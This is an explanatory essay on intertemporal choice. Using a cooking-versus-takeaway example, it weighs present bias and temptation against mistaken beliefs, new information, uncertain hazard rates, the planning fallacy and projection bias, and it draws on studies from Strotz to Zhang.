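# Telling temptation from mistaken belief in what people choose

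## One choice and its rival explanations

People often make a plan and then act against it. They resolve to save and spend the money instead, or they buy a gym membership and stay at home. Economists and psychologists study such cases as part of intertemporal choice, meaning decisions whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. Their explanations fall into two broad groups. The person may have given in to temptation, which is a pull at the moment of choice toward an option that the person, given the same facts, does not endorse when judging from a distance. Or the person may have had the facts wrong, or learned something new after making the plan. The same behaviour can fit any of these explanations, but they differ in what they imply about the person's wishes and about what would help.

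A person plans in the morning to cook dinner, then orders takeaway at seven that evening. At least four explanations could account for this.

One of them wanted to cook and still thinks cooking was the better idea, but has known for years that by seven they usually reach for the phone instead. Another feels the same pull but has never noticed it, and at breakfast was confident they would cook. A third feels no special pull. They thought the recipe took half an hour, then read it properly at seven and found that it takes ninety minutes. A fourth was right about the recipe, but their train stood outside the station for an hour. By the time they got home, cooking was a worse idea than it had been that morning, so they had a good reason to change their mind.

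### Temptation in numbers

The standard model of temptation over time fits on one line. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the field, write it like this:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here u is what the person feels in a given period, pleasant or unpleasant, and U is the total as the person weighs it at time t. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience, which compounds with each period of delay. The factor β (beta) represents present bias, an extra discount applied once to everything that is not immediate, so next year takes the same extra discount as tomorrow. If β = 1, there is no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias. Laibson called this scheme "quasi-hyperbolic" in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) because it is a simpler approximation of the hyperbolic discount curves that psychologists had drawn from animal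 and human choices.

Suppose that, compared with ordering takeaway, cooking lowers utility by 6 in the evening, through chopping and washing-up, and raises it by 10 later, through better sleep, lunch for tomorrow and money saved. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias* that discounting applies to felt utility, not to payments. The saving belongs in the 10, although the bill is paid tonight, because money spent now mostly means going without something else later. Ordinary impatience hardly matters over a single day, so δ can be 1.

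If the person has a β of 0.5, then in the morning β halves both the effort and the benefit, because both lie in the future. Cooking is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, which is more than zero, so the person plans to cook. At seven the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future and counts half. Cooking is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so the person orders. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the person ranks the same options differently at different dates even though they have learned nothing new and their tastes have not changed.

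Ericson and Laibson work through the same structure with exercise and napping. If c is the immediate cost and b the later benefit, a person makes the plan and then reverses it whenever b > c > βb. For the dinner, this is 10 > 6 > 5, so the reversal occurs only if β is below 0.6. Someone with a β of 0.7 also has present bias, but cooking at seven is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to them, so they cook. If the dish were more laborious, with a cost of 8, the evening value would fall to −1 and they would not cook it, though they would still have planned to. So someone who keeps a plan may still be tempted, and the same person can keep plans to cook easy dishes but abandon plans to cook laborious ones.

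Calling the evening choice a mistake is a further step. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging such cases by "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1. By that standard cooking is worth 4, and the person who orders gives that up. Ericson and Laibson are more careful. They use the term "present-focused" for the wider family of models because "bias" implies that the behaviour is an error. They have a point, since the person at seven bears the effort of cooking. The definition of temptation given above requires only that the person, thinking about the evening from a distance and with the same facts, prefers cooking, not that this preference is the right one.

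How strongly people favor the present is separate from how they expect to choose in the future. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 1999) compared two kinds of people who have the same β and differ only in their beliefs about their own future choices. A sophisticated person foresees their present bias, while a naive person expects to want in the evening what they want now. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2000) added the cases in between by giving each person a perceived β, the value they expect to have in the future. Perceived β equals the true β for a sophisticated person, 1 for a naive person, and a value between the two for a partially naive person.

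In the dinner example, the sophisticated person predicts an evening value of −1 and knows that they will order. Their "plan" to cook is a wish, because they don't expect to do it. The naive person predicts 10 − 6 = 4 and expects to cook. A partially naive person with a perceived β of 0.7 predicts 1 and also expects to cook, while one with a perceived β of 0.55 predicts −0.5 and correctly expects to order. A fair amount of self-knowledge can therefore leave the forecast as wrong as none would. At seven they all order, because their true β is 0.5.

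### Beliefs that stay wrong and beliefs that change

A person who feels no temptation (β = 1) may still order dinner every night if they believe cooking costs 12 when it really costs 6. Cooking seems worth 10 − 12 = −2 to them both in the morning and at seven, so they never plan to cook. They break no plan by ordering, but each time they miss a dinner that would have been worth 4 to them. From their orders alone, nobody could tell them apart from someone who knows the true cost but gets a later benefit of only 4 from home cooking, instead of 10.

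A false belief can produce a reversal if it changes between plan and action, but not if it stays constant. Suppose that in the morning the person estimates the cost of cooking at 6. Cooking is then worth 4, so they plan to cook. By seven they estimate the cost at 12, which makes cooking worth −2, so they order. This reproduces the running example without any present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, call this pattern "belief-based" dynamic inconsistency, as opposed to the "discounting-based" kind that β produces. In their model, a person underestimates other future demands on their time, takes on too much, and puts the work off when those demands arrive.

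The person does the same sums either way, but whether the takeaway was a mistake depends on which of the two estimates was false. If the effort of cooking is really 12, the morning plan was wrong and the takeaway was sensible. If it is really 6, the plan was sound and the takeaway was the mistake, because at seven a tired person looked at a full sink and overestimated the job.

Both estimates may also have been correct. Suppose the effort of cooking is 4.5 on four evenings out of five and 12 on the fifth, when the train is late. The average is 6, so a person who says "6" at breakfast is right. On the fifth evening they are also right to say "12" and order food, because they have learned that the train is late. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, require a consistent person's early ranking of the options to match the correct average of what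 those options will later turn out to be worth. Someone who expects 6 every morning and finds it is 12 every evening fails that test, although both people do the same thing on an evening when the train is late.

Ericson and Laibson distinguish new information from time inconsistency using what they call state-contingent preferences, which are preferences for each way the day might go. A runner who stays at home with a twisted ankle is not being inconsistent if they would have agreed in advance that a twisted ankle means no run. For the dinner, one could ask the person in the morning what they want to do if they get home at half past eight. If they say takeaway, then ordering one after a late train is part of the plan.

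Changes of taste also count as new information, but they can be hard to tell from forecasting errors. A person who feels queasy at seven has learned something, while one who is ravenous at seven, as on every other evening, has made a forecasting error if they planned dinner on a full stomach without allowing for that hunger. Psychologists call this projection bias, the habit of assuming that one's present tastes will last. In *Time's Influence*, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) treat it as separate from both present bias and underestimating how long tasks take.

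### A false belief about oneself

Naivety is a false belief too. In *Choice and Procrastination* O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a partially naive person is certain about their future self-control, and wrong. Any attempt to sort people into the tempted and the mistaken will therefore put the naive person under both headings. The values of cooking, relative to takeaway, show how close they come to someone who merely misjudged the recipe:

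| Person | β | Value judged in the morning | Evening value the person predicts | Actual judgement at seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, sophisticated | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tempted, naive | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Constant false belief (cost 12) | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Cost estimate rises from 6 to 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| New information (late train) | 1 | 4 | 4 on average | −2 |

The naive person and the person whose estimate rises both predict 4 and both end up ordering, but their false beliefs have different effects. If the naive person learned the truth about themselves, so that their perceived β dropped to 0.5, cooking would still be worth −1 to them at seven and they would still order. They would only lose their confident forecast, and perhaps not buy the vegetables at lunchtime. For the person who underestimated the recipe, the false belief is the whole reason they didn't follow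 their plan. With the right figure at breakfast, they would not have planned to cook that dish. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question how much of people's underestimation of their own procrastination comes from naivety about their present bias, and how much from overconfidence about the effort a task will take.

The two causes can also combine so that neither is enough alone. Suppose a person has a β of 0.8 and their estimate of the cost rises from 6 to 9 during the day. In the morning cooking is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and at seven it is worth 8 − 9 = −1, so they plan to cook and then order. They would still have cooked if the cost had stayed at 6 (8 − 6 = 2), or if the cost had risen but they had no present bias (10 − 9 = 1). If asked whether temptation or the recipe made them order, they could truthfully say that removing either one would have led them to cook.

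### Why the difference matters for helping

Accurate information helps the mistaken person, though it doesn't always lead them to cook. Someone who has always believed that the effort of cooking is 12 needs to learn that it is 6, which raises the value they place on cooking from −2 to 4. Someone who regularly underestimates the effort needs the true figure in the morning, so that they can choose an easier dish or order food without feeling guilty. Breig and colleagues argue that the useful tool for such people is information about how their own past plans turned out.

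The sophisticated tempted person already has every fact right but may want help keeping to the plan. One form of help is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a future option and offers no other gain. Gülüm Taş and colleagues find that commitment devices are the remedy researchers report most often for present bias. Suppose a friend collects a forfeit worth 1.5, felt immediately, whenever the person orders takeaway. At seven, ordering is now worth −1.5 and cooking −1, so the person cooks, as they wanted to at breakfast. The naive person would also cook under this arrangement, but would see no reason to pay for it because they expect to cook anyway.

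The same forfeit only harms the person with the late train. Cooking is worth −2 to them that evening, so they still order and pay 1.5 for making the right decision. The person who wrongly believes that cooking costs 12 also pays every evening, when one sentence about the recipe would have corrected that belief.

A computer program that learns what people want from what they choose has the same difficulty. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that such programs usually treat any departure from a person's best option as random noise. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. The same is true of a program that records takeaway orders on most evenings and starts suggesting restaurants at half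 past six. This helps someone whose trains keep running late, but someone who meant to cook now faces the temptation half an hour earlier.

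## The case for temptation

Most economic work on temptation goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagined a person who makes the best spending plan they can and is free to reconsider it later. He asked whether they would follow the plan if everything they had expected about their future wishes and means turned out to be true, which rules out mistaken belief and new information as reasons for changing it. He concluded that people would still generally depart from their plans.

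### Why only a constant rate keeps a plan safe

A person gives weight λ(d) to something d years away, with λ(0) = 1. In 1956, how they plan to divide their money between 1957 and 1958 depends on the ratio λ(2)/λ(1). When 1957 arrives, the same division depends on λ(1)/λ(0). If the two ratios are equal, the person keeps to the old plan. If they differ, the person will reverse their choice between some pairs of rewards. For example, suppose the ratio is 0.9 in 1956 and 0.8 in 1957, and the choice is between something worth 85 in 1957 and something worth 100 in 1958. In 1956 the later reward counts as 90 against 85, so the person plans to wait. In 1957 it counts as 80 against 85, so they don't. Such reversals are ruled out for every pair of dates only if each extra year shrinks the weight by the same factor, so that λ(d) = δᵈ, which is discounting at a constant rate.

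Discounting by date does not make people revise their plans. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, he values it as much in March as on the 25th, but if he values it because it is close, he values it more as the day approaches. Similarly, someone who dislikes cooking on Fridays can allow for that on Monday, while someone who dislikes cooking tonight, whichever night it is, will keep revising their plans.

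A person who knows this about themselves can bind their future self, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest. They can also look for the best plan that they will actually carry out. The person with a β of 0.5 won't cook the dish they planned, but they would make an omelette that takes 2 in effort and brings 5 in benefit. Although the omelette is worth 1.5 to them in the morning and the dish 2, the omelette is still worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 at seven, so they make it. Strotz was fairly confident in people's judgement about years that all lie some way off, but he worried about choices that bring immediate pleasure and leave people worse off later.

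### The hyperbolic curve

The proof doesn't show in which direction real people depart from a constant discount rate. Strotz supposed that most of us are born overvaluing near rewards, and pointed to resolutions that people always plan to start next month. A hyperbolic discount curve gives near rewards this extra weight. In its most common form, a reward of size A at a delay of d is worth A/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

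Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and the person can have 100 dollars on one day or 110 dollars the day after.

| Days until the 100 dollars | Present value of 100 dollars | Present value of 110 dollars a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100 dollars |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | either |
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 dollars |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait the extra day for ten dollars more. Five days before the smaller payment, they value the two options equally, and after that they prefer the 100 dollars. With a constant discount rate, the 30 days would shrink both values by the same factor and wouldn't change which one the person prefers.

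The curve produces this reversal only if people are so impatient that k is above 0.1, which makes 100 dollars a month away worth less than 25 today. Present bias produces the same reversal with milder discounting. With β = 0.9 and no other discounting, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 99 today, so people prefer 100 now. When both payments are a month further away, the 110 is worth 99 and the 100 is worth 90, so they prefer the 110.

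In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) looked for such reversals in six hungry pigeons. Pecking one key gave a bird two seconds at the food hopper. Pecking the other gave it four seconds, but the food came four seconds later. When the smaller portion came almost at once, all six birds took it. As the experimenters added the same delay to both portions, all six switched to the larger one before the added delay reached eight seconds. When the delay went back to almost nothing, four birds returned to the smaller portion and two stayed with the larger one. The birds made about 40 choices in each of 320 sessions, so they had plenty of chances to learn what each key would bring.

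People show the pattern too. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied how far off both were. As the delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. This is strong evidence that almost anyone will reverse at some delay, but it doesn't show how often plans fail in daily life or establish the exact discount curve. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, fitted curves to the choices of 107 people and found little evidence that the curves could predict the delay at which each person would switch.

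Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, compares the effect to walking towards a low building that for a while hides a taller one behind it. His main argument concerns experienced addicts who work hard to quit, relapse with full knowledge of the consequences, and then try again. Beginners may take up a drug because they don't foresee the trouble it will bring, but these addicts do foresee it. Addiction could be a consistent choice for people who always care little about the future, but they would have no reason to work at quitting. The argument relies on what addicts report about themselves, though the same pattern is familiar from milder habits.

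Ainslie admits that the curve cannot explain everything. For example, a television programme that shows drugs can set off a craving without bringing the drug any closer. He suggests that a person who feels the first pull takes it as a sign that they may give in, and that this prediction strengthens the appetite. Some evidence links craving to what a person expects to be able to have. Observant Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath report little craving that day.

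### Temptation that a person resists

For Strotz and Ainslie, temptation matters because people give in to it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) proposed that it can also matter when people resist it. They looked at preferences over menus, the sets of options from which a person will choose later. Their example is a woman who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by noon. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant even if she would have resisted the hamburger elsewhere, because resisting is unpleasant.

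For the dinner, such a person's morning ranking is

{cook} ≻ {cook, takeaway} ≻ {takeaway}

where ≻ means "is strictly better than". They would rather not have takeaway available, so it tempts them. They would still rather have both options than takeaway alone, because they expect to cook. If they expected to give in, the last two menus would lead to the same meal and they would be indifferent between them. A person who felt no temptation would be indifferent between the first two, since an option they don't want would do them no harm.

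The condition behind this ranking is set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines the two is no better than A and no worse than B:

A ≽ B implies A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

The idea is that an option nobody chooses can do harm by tempting but can never help, and that only the most tempting option on a menu does harm. Together with three standard assumptions about rational choice, this gives every menu a value:

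U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y range over the options in A, u is an option's value when it is the only one available, and v is its pull at the moment of choice. Suppose cooking has u = 4 and v = 0, and takeaway has u = 0 and v = 3. At seven the person compares 4 + 0 with 0 + 3 and cooks. The menu with both options is worth 4 − 3 = 1, while cooking alone is worth 4 and takeaway alone is worth 0. The self-control needed to resist takeaway therefore takes 3 off the value of cooking. If the pull of takeaway rises to 5, the person orders it, and the menu with both options is worth 5 − 5 = 0, the same as takeaway alone.

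This differs from present bias when someone keeps their plans. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.7 knows that they will cook the dish that costs 6, so they would give nothing to have takeaway removed. Gul and Pesendorfer's person will also cook, but would give as much as 3 to have it removed. Their preferences don't change between morning and evening, so they are tempted without being time-inconsistent. That makes it easier to say what is good for them, because Gul and Pesendorfer treat them as a single person, who is better off without takeaway. Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so removing takeaway helps the one at breakfast but harms the one at seven.

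Set betweenness can fail for understandable reasons. Someone whose train may be late could prefer having both options to having only one. Gul and Pesendorfer also mention that temptations might add up, so a person who could easily resist either the pizzeria or the noodle bar alone might find it exhausting to resist both.

A log of dinners cannot reveal costly self-control, because a person who exercises it cooks every night. A researcher would have to ask the person in the morning to rank the three menus, with something at stake, and then sometimes give them the open menu even though they had asked for the restricted one. The researcher would also need the person's forecast of what they will do, because someone who expects to give in on some evenings and feel no pull on others would rank the menus in the same order, even if resisting had no cost.

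Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, ran a laboratory experiment along these lines. In a dull task, 120 participants watched a changing number and earned two dollars for each of five correct answers. The temptation was to read a strange personal story by someone else in the room, which meant giving up payment for one answer. Beforehand, they ranked three menus: no story, a guaranteed story, and the chance to decide during the task. Half the time they got the chance to decide, however they had ranked it. Otherwise a lottery favoured the menus they had ranked higher, which gave them a reason to rank truthfully.

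In the initial rankings, 36% of participants put the open menu strictly between "no story" and "story", with "no story" first. Random ranking would have produced about 8%. Toussaert also checked whether people would give up a little money or time for the menus they preferred, and a stricter count using those answers gave 23%. Almost all of these participants predicted that they would resist. Only one of those who then faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. Just 2.5% gave the ranking that standard present bias implies for someone who expects to give in.

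The forecasts make it hard to explain these rankings by occasional lapses. But people may prefer a short menu for other reasons, and Toussaert mentions avoiding regret and the burden of too many options. The stakes were also small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common costly self-control is with food or cigarettes. Field studies of commitment deal with stronger temptations, but they seldom show what people who wanted a restriction would have done without it.

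### Errors in one direction

The most general argument for temptation starts from the fact that people's departures from their plans mostly go the same way, and it requires no particular curve or theory of menus. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, lists familiar resolutions: to quit smoking next month, to get up early tomorrow and exercise, to start saving for retirement next month. The oldest is Saint Augustine's prayer for chastity, "but not yet". In every case the comfort comes now and the effort later, and hardly anyone makes the opposite kind of resolution, such as to exercise less next year.

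Ignorance alone does not explain this pattern. Someone who is bad at guessing how much work dinner will be should guess too high about as often as too low. On some days they would plan to cook and then find the recipe too long, and on others they would plan to order, notice that the recipe was easier than they had thought, and cook. Consistently underestimating effort would produce errors in one direction, but that bias would itself need an explanation.

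Present bias allows only one of these reversals, from cooking to takeaway. A person who plans in the morning to order has already judged that the benefit of cooking is smaller than the effort, and at seven the benefit counts for even less. If planned takeaways often turned into home-cooked dinners, present bias could not be the reason. O'Donoghue and Rabin grant that the model is not literally correct but defend it as a "disciplined" improvement on standard economics, and the fact that it rules out one of the reversals is a good example of that discipline.

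Dean (2022) points out in *Time Preferences* that random changes of taste should also shift choices in both directions. In an experiment he cites, 60% of thirsty people chose juice immediately over twice as much juice five minutes later. When both servings were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller one. If tastes had only fluctuated randomly, the two shares should have been about equal. Strack and Taubinsky, however, have questioned how much such shifts can prove.

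The evidence is weaker for money. Glautier and colleagues describe a study by Kable and Glimcher (2010), which added a 60-day delay to both of two payments. Where the hyperbolic curve implied a reversal, most people kept their preference, and those who changed were as likely to switch to the smaller payment as to the larger one. Defenders of the temptation explanation can answer that people rarely consume money on the day it arrives, whereas they drink juice at once. The argument from direction is therefore strongest where the pleasure or effort is immediate, as with cooking.

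The best reply, which Dean takes from Gabaix and Laibson, is that ignorance can bias choices in a consistent direction. If people see rewards less clearly the further off they are, and sensibly adjust unclear estimates towards zero, they will undervalue future rewards along a hyperbolic curve even if immediate rewards don't tempt them.

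## The case for mistaken or changing beliefs

The idea that distance distorts judgement is much older than economics. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in Lamb's translation), Socrates explains weakness as an error of measurement. He rejects the view, which most people hold, that someone can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes them.

Socrates starts from a premise that the others grant him, that pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. People call overindulgence bad because it leads to illness and poverty, and they call surgery good because it leads to health. But if "good" and "pleasant" mean the same thing, the common explanation that people knowingly do bad things because pleasure overcomes them becomes absurd, since it means that they do bad things because the good overcomes them. Socrates can make sense of this only as accepting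 a larger evil for a smaller good. He thinks nobody would do that knowingly, so the person must have misjudged how large the good and the evil were.

Socrates thinks that pleasures and pains mislead people by seeming larger when they are near, just as objects look larger and sounds seem louder. His proposed cure is an art of measurement, which would compare near and distant pleasures and pains by the same standard. Plato has him conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

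In the dinner example, the person at seven o'clock sees a benefit of 10 as if it were 5. They do the same sum as someone with a β of 0.5 and also order. The difference would appear if somebody showed them the true figure. Socrates expects a correct measurement to remove the appearance's power, whereas the person in Strotz's account already has the correct figure and orders anyway. Ainslie's experienced addicts, who know what a relapse will bring, are therefore a hard case for Socrates.

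Socrates' argument also depends on his premise that people value only pleasure. If they value other things too, someone can know that takeaway is the worse choice and still order it because it is more pleasant, without any contradiction. Socrates also doesn't explain why near pleasures look larger. Some recent interpreters suppose that a non-rational desire makes them look that way, in which case temptation would cause the false belief.

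Modern defenders of the belief explanation disagree about whether people are mistaken at all. Some argue that what looks like impatience is often the correct response to an uncertain world, while others argue that people make predictable errors about their own future.

### Rewards that may never arrive

Someone who waits for a reward may never get it, because a debtor can default and thieves can raid an animal's food store. The hazard rate, λ, is the risk of loss per day. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the reward is still there on day t is e^(−λt), which shrinks by the same factor every day. A sensible person would then discount at a constant rate and stick to their plans. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, Sozou (1998) asked what happens if the person doesn't know λ.

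Suppose they think low rates more likely than high ones, with an exponential distribution whose mean is k. To find the chance that the reward survives to day t, they average over all the rates it might have:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve that Ainslie and others fitted to choices, and it requires no temptation. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time was probably safe from the start. The exponential distribution makes the result exact, but *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that averaging over uncertain rates gives roughly this shape more generally.

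However, the same curve leads to different behaviour depending on whether it comes from tastes or from uncertainty about the hazard rate. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31, with k = 0.2 per day, both kinds of person plan on day 0 to wait for the 110. Someone whose tastes followed the curve would switch to the 100 in the last few days. Sozou's person would still wait, because after s days without a loss their average estimate of the hazard rate falls from k to k/(1 + ks). By day 30 it is 0.2/7, or about 0.029, and at that rate 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 107 today.

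The general reason is that reaching day s divides the value of both rewards by the same number, S(s), so it cannot change their order. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that such a person should become even more resolved as the date approaches. This is right if each reward could disappear separately, because the survival of both is then stronger evidence that the risk is low.

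But if a stranger offered this person 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, they would take the 100, because they have no record of waiting safely that would lower their estimate of the risk. Sozou's result could therefore explain reversals in experiments that vary the delay from one offer to the next, as Kirby and Herrnstein did, but it cannot explain why a person makes a plan and then drops it.

Even for separate offers, the risks would have to be very high. A k of 0.2 implies a 17% chance of losing the reward within a day, which is plausible for fruit on a bush but not for a payment from a university. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) also points out Sozou's strong assumption that people value a delayed reward at its size times the chance of getting it, which means they don't mind the wait itself.

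### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin explained real changes of plan by making the timing of the reward uncertain. In their example, a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries will probably ripen soon, while the blackberries have more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may strip the bushes at any time.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 125 and due on day 20. The crows come at a constant rate of 5% a day, and each crop has a 4% chance of ripening on each day before its due date. On day 0 the blackberries are worth 72 to the bird and the raspberries 68, so it watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 8, the raspberries are worth 91 and the blackberries 87, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

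The blackberries were attractive at first mainly because they might ripen early. Without that chance, they would have been worth only 46 on day 0, against 61 for the raspberries. Each day without ripe fruit makes an early meal less likely. The bird loses more from this with the blackberries, because they are the larger meal. The chance of early raspberries falls too, but they are due in two days anyway.

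This is a preference reversal in the direction that present bias predicts. By the definitions used here, it is a response to new information, because the bird did not know on day 0 that the fruit would still not be ripe. The bird gains by switching and would have had no reason on day 0 to prevent the switch. An observer who recorded only the two choices could easily mistake the reversal for time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky prove a theorem about this problem.

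The result depends on what can happen early. If only the raspberries had a chance of ripening in the first few days, waiting in vain would count against them but not against the blackberries. Dasgupta and Maskin also apply their model to chores, using O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of someone who puts off a seven-hour tax return in early April and faces eight hours of work two weeks later. The model fits chores less well, because berries may ripen early on their own, but neither a tax return nor a dinner will happen early on its own.

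### A wait that grows longer

Many rewards have no due date. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, McGuire and Kable (2013) argue that giving up a wait can be sensible even if the person was right to start it, depending on how waiting times are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, most waits are short but a few are extremely long, so someone who has already waited a long time is probably in one of the long ones.

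Suppose the person plans to cook, but a housemate is bringing the ingredients. In each column below, the housemate takes ten minutes on average.

| Minutes already waited | Further wait expected if any time up to 20 minutes is equally likely | Further wait expected if the chance of arrival never changes | Further wait expected if times are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
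| 15 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |

The heavy-tailed column uses (10/(10 + t))² as the chance of waiting more than t minutes. If the housemate hasn't arrived after t minutes, the chance of an arrival in the next minute is about 2/(10 + t), which falls from 20% at the start to 5% after half an hour. If cooking is worth 4 more than takeaway and each minute of hungry waiting subtracts 0.2, waiting another minute is worthwhile only while the chance of an arrival is above 5%. So the person should wait 30 minutes and then order.

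The person could have said at the start that they would wait only until half past, even though giving up the dinner after half an hour of hunger looks like weak will to an observer. Someone who expected to wait as long as it took, and then couldn't stand the hunger, would have predicted a longer wait.

McGuire and Kable asked people how much longer they would expect various everyday waits to last. In several cases, people predicted a longer remaining wait when more time had already passed. This shows that people often have a good reason to stop waiting, but not that they stop for that reason. McGuire and Kable also apply the argument to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait for a second. A child who doesn't know how long the wait will be may reasonably lose confidence as the minutes pass.

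Children also need to believe that the second marshmallow will come. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children in the ordinary version waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. Two other groups, who had first encountered failed commitments, averaged 535 and 394 seconds. Trust makes a large difference to what looks like self-control. Age also mattered, as four-year-olds waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds even after allowing for the group they were in.

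These explanations are weakest when people know the length of the wait and have no reason to doubt the reward. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons had ample practice with a fixed schedule and still took the smaller portion when it was coming soon.

### Plans that take too little time into account

Other defenders of the belief explanation accept that people get things wrong. The best-known error is the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 term for people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take them, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took more than 55. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days.

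Buehler and colleagues found that people predict how long a task will take by imagining its steps, and pay little attention to how long earlier tasks took. Imagined steps seldom include interruptions, so people mostly underestimate the time. This helps answer an objection to the belief explanation, that ignorant people should guess too high about as often as too low. When the researchers had students connect their prediction for an assignment with their experience of earlier ones, the predictions were no longer too optimistic on average.

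Late theses are not enough to show that students misjudged how long the work would take, because a student with naive present bias would also predict an early finish and then keep putting off the work. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how long the students spent working as well as when they finished. The dinner example is clearer. If a person expects a recipe to take thirty minutes and it takes ninety minutes from the time they start cooking, procrastination does not explain the error.

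### Projecting today's state onto tomorrow

People also misjudge how they will feel, often because they expect their present tastes to last. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave this projection bias a simple form in 2003. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, writes it as

predicted utility = α × (utility in today's state) + (1 − α) × (true utility in the future state)

where α runs from 0, for a correct forecast, to 1, for someone who expects to feel exactly as they do now. Suppose cooking costs 4 in effort when the person is rested and 12 when they are tired. At breakfast they are rested, and with an α of 0.75 they predict a cost of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 for the evening. Cooking seems worth 10 − 6 = 4, so they plan to do it. At seven they are tired, the cost is 12, and they order. Projection bias has turned an ordinary tired evening into a broken plan.

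The same person could make the opposite error. If they are tired on Friday night and think about cooking on Saturday, when they will be rested, they predict a cost of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 and see nothing to gain, though the gain would be 6. Present bias would not make the forecast depend on how tired the person is when they make it.

Zhang reviews field studies which find that the day's weather affects orders for winter products, car purchases and bookings for outdoor films. But weather may also change what people notice or what weather they expect next. Zhang therefore ran an online experiment with 430 participants, in two sessions two days apart. In each session they counted the zeros in ten large grids of ones and zeros, a task chosen because it is tedious. After a two-minute rest, they might have to do one more grid for a bonus.

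During the first session, participants gave the lowest payment they would accept for an extra grid at the end of that session, and for one at the end of the second. Either payment would arrive straight after the first session, so only the date of the work differed. To test the effect of tiredness, some participants answered after one grid and others after nine. Since everyone would rest before any extra grid, being tired when they answered should not have changed the payment they asked for.

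Tiredness made more difference than the two-day delay did. Tired participants asked for more money than fresh ones for both dates, and they expected to be more tired when the work came. An economist who ignored this would misjudge their patience. Suppose, with invented figures, that the later grid will really feel like 80 pence worth of effort. A fresh person who asks for 50 pence seems to have a two-day discount factor of 0.63, while a tired person who asks for 72 pence seems to have one of 0.9. The second factor is 44% higher, the largest gap Zhang reports between the discount factors inferred from the two states.

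In the second session, the gap between tired and fresh participants disappeared. Zhang concludes that most of them had not known how they would feel after the rest and learned it from the first session. Projection bias in the original sense should have persisted despite that experience. The result is good evidence that ignorance can look like a time preference, but it also limits how much ignorance can explain, because someone who has come home tired on hundreds of evenings has had far more practice than Zhang's participants and should have stopped making this kind of error long ago. The experiment also did not test whether people abandon plans.

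Zhang also asked participants about their habits. A survey measure of projection and measures of time preference both helped predict procrastination at work. Only the time-preference measures predicted saving, and only the projection measure predicted whether people had been vaccinated against COVID-19. These are correlations, but they suggest that how much each cause matters depends on the area of life.

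### Why anyone would pay for a restriction

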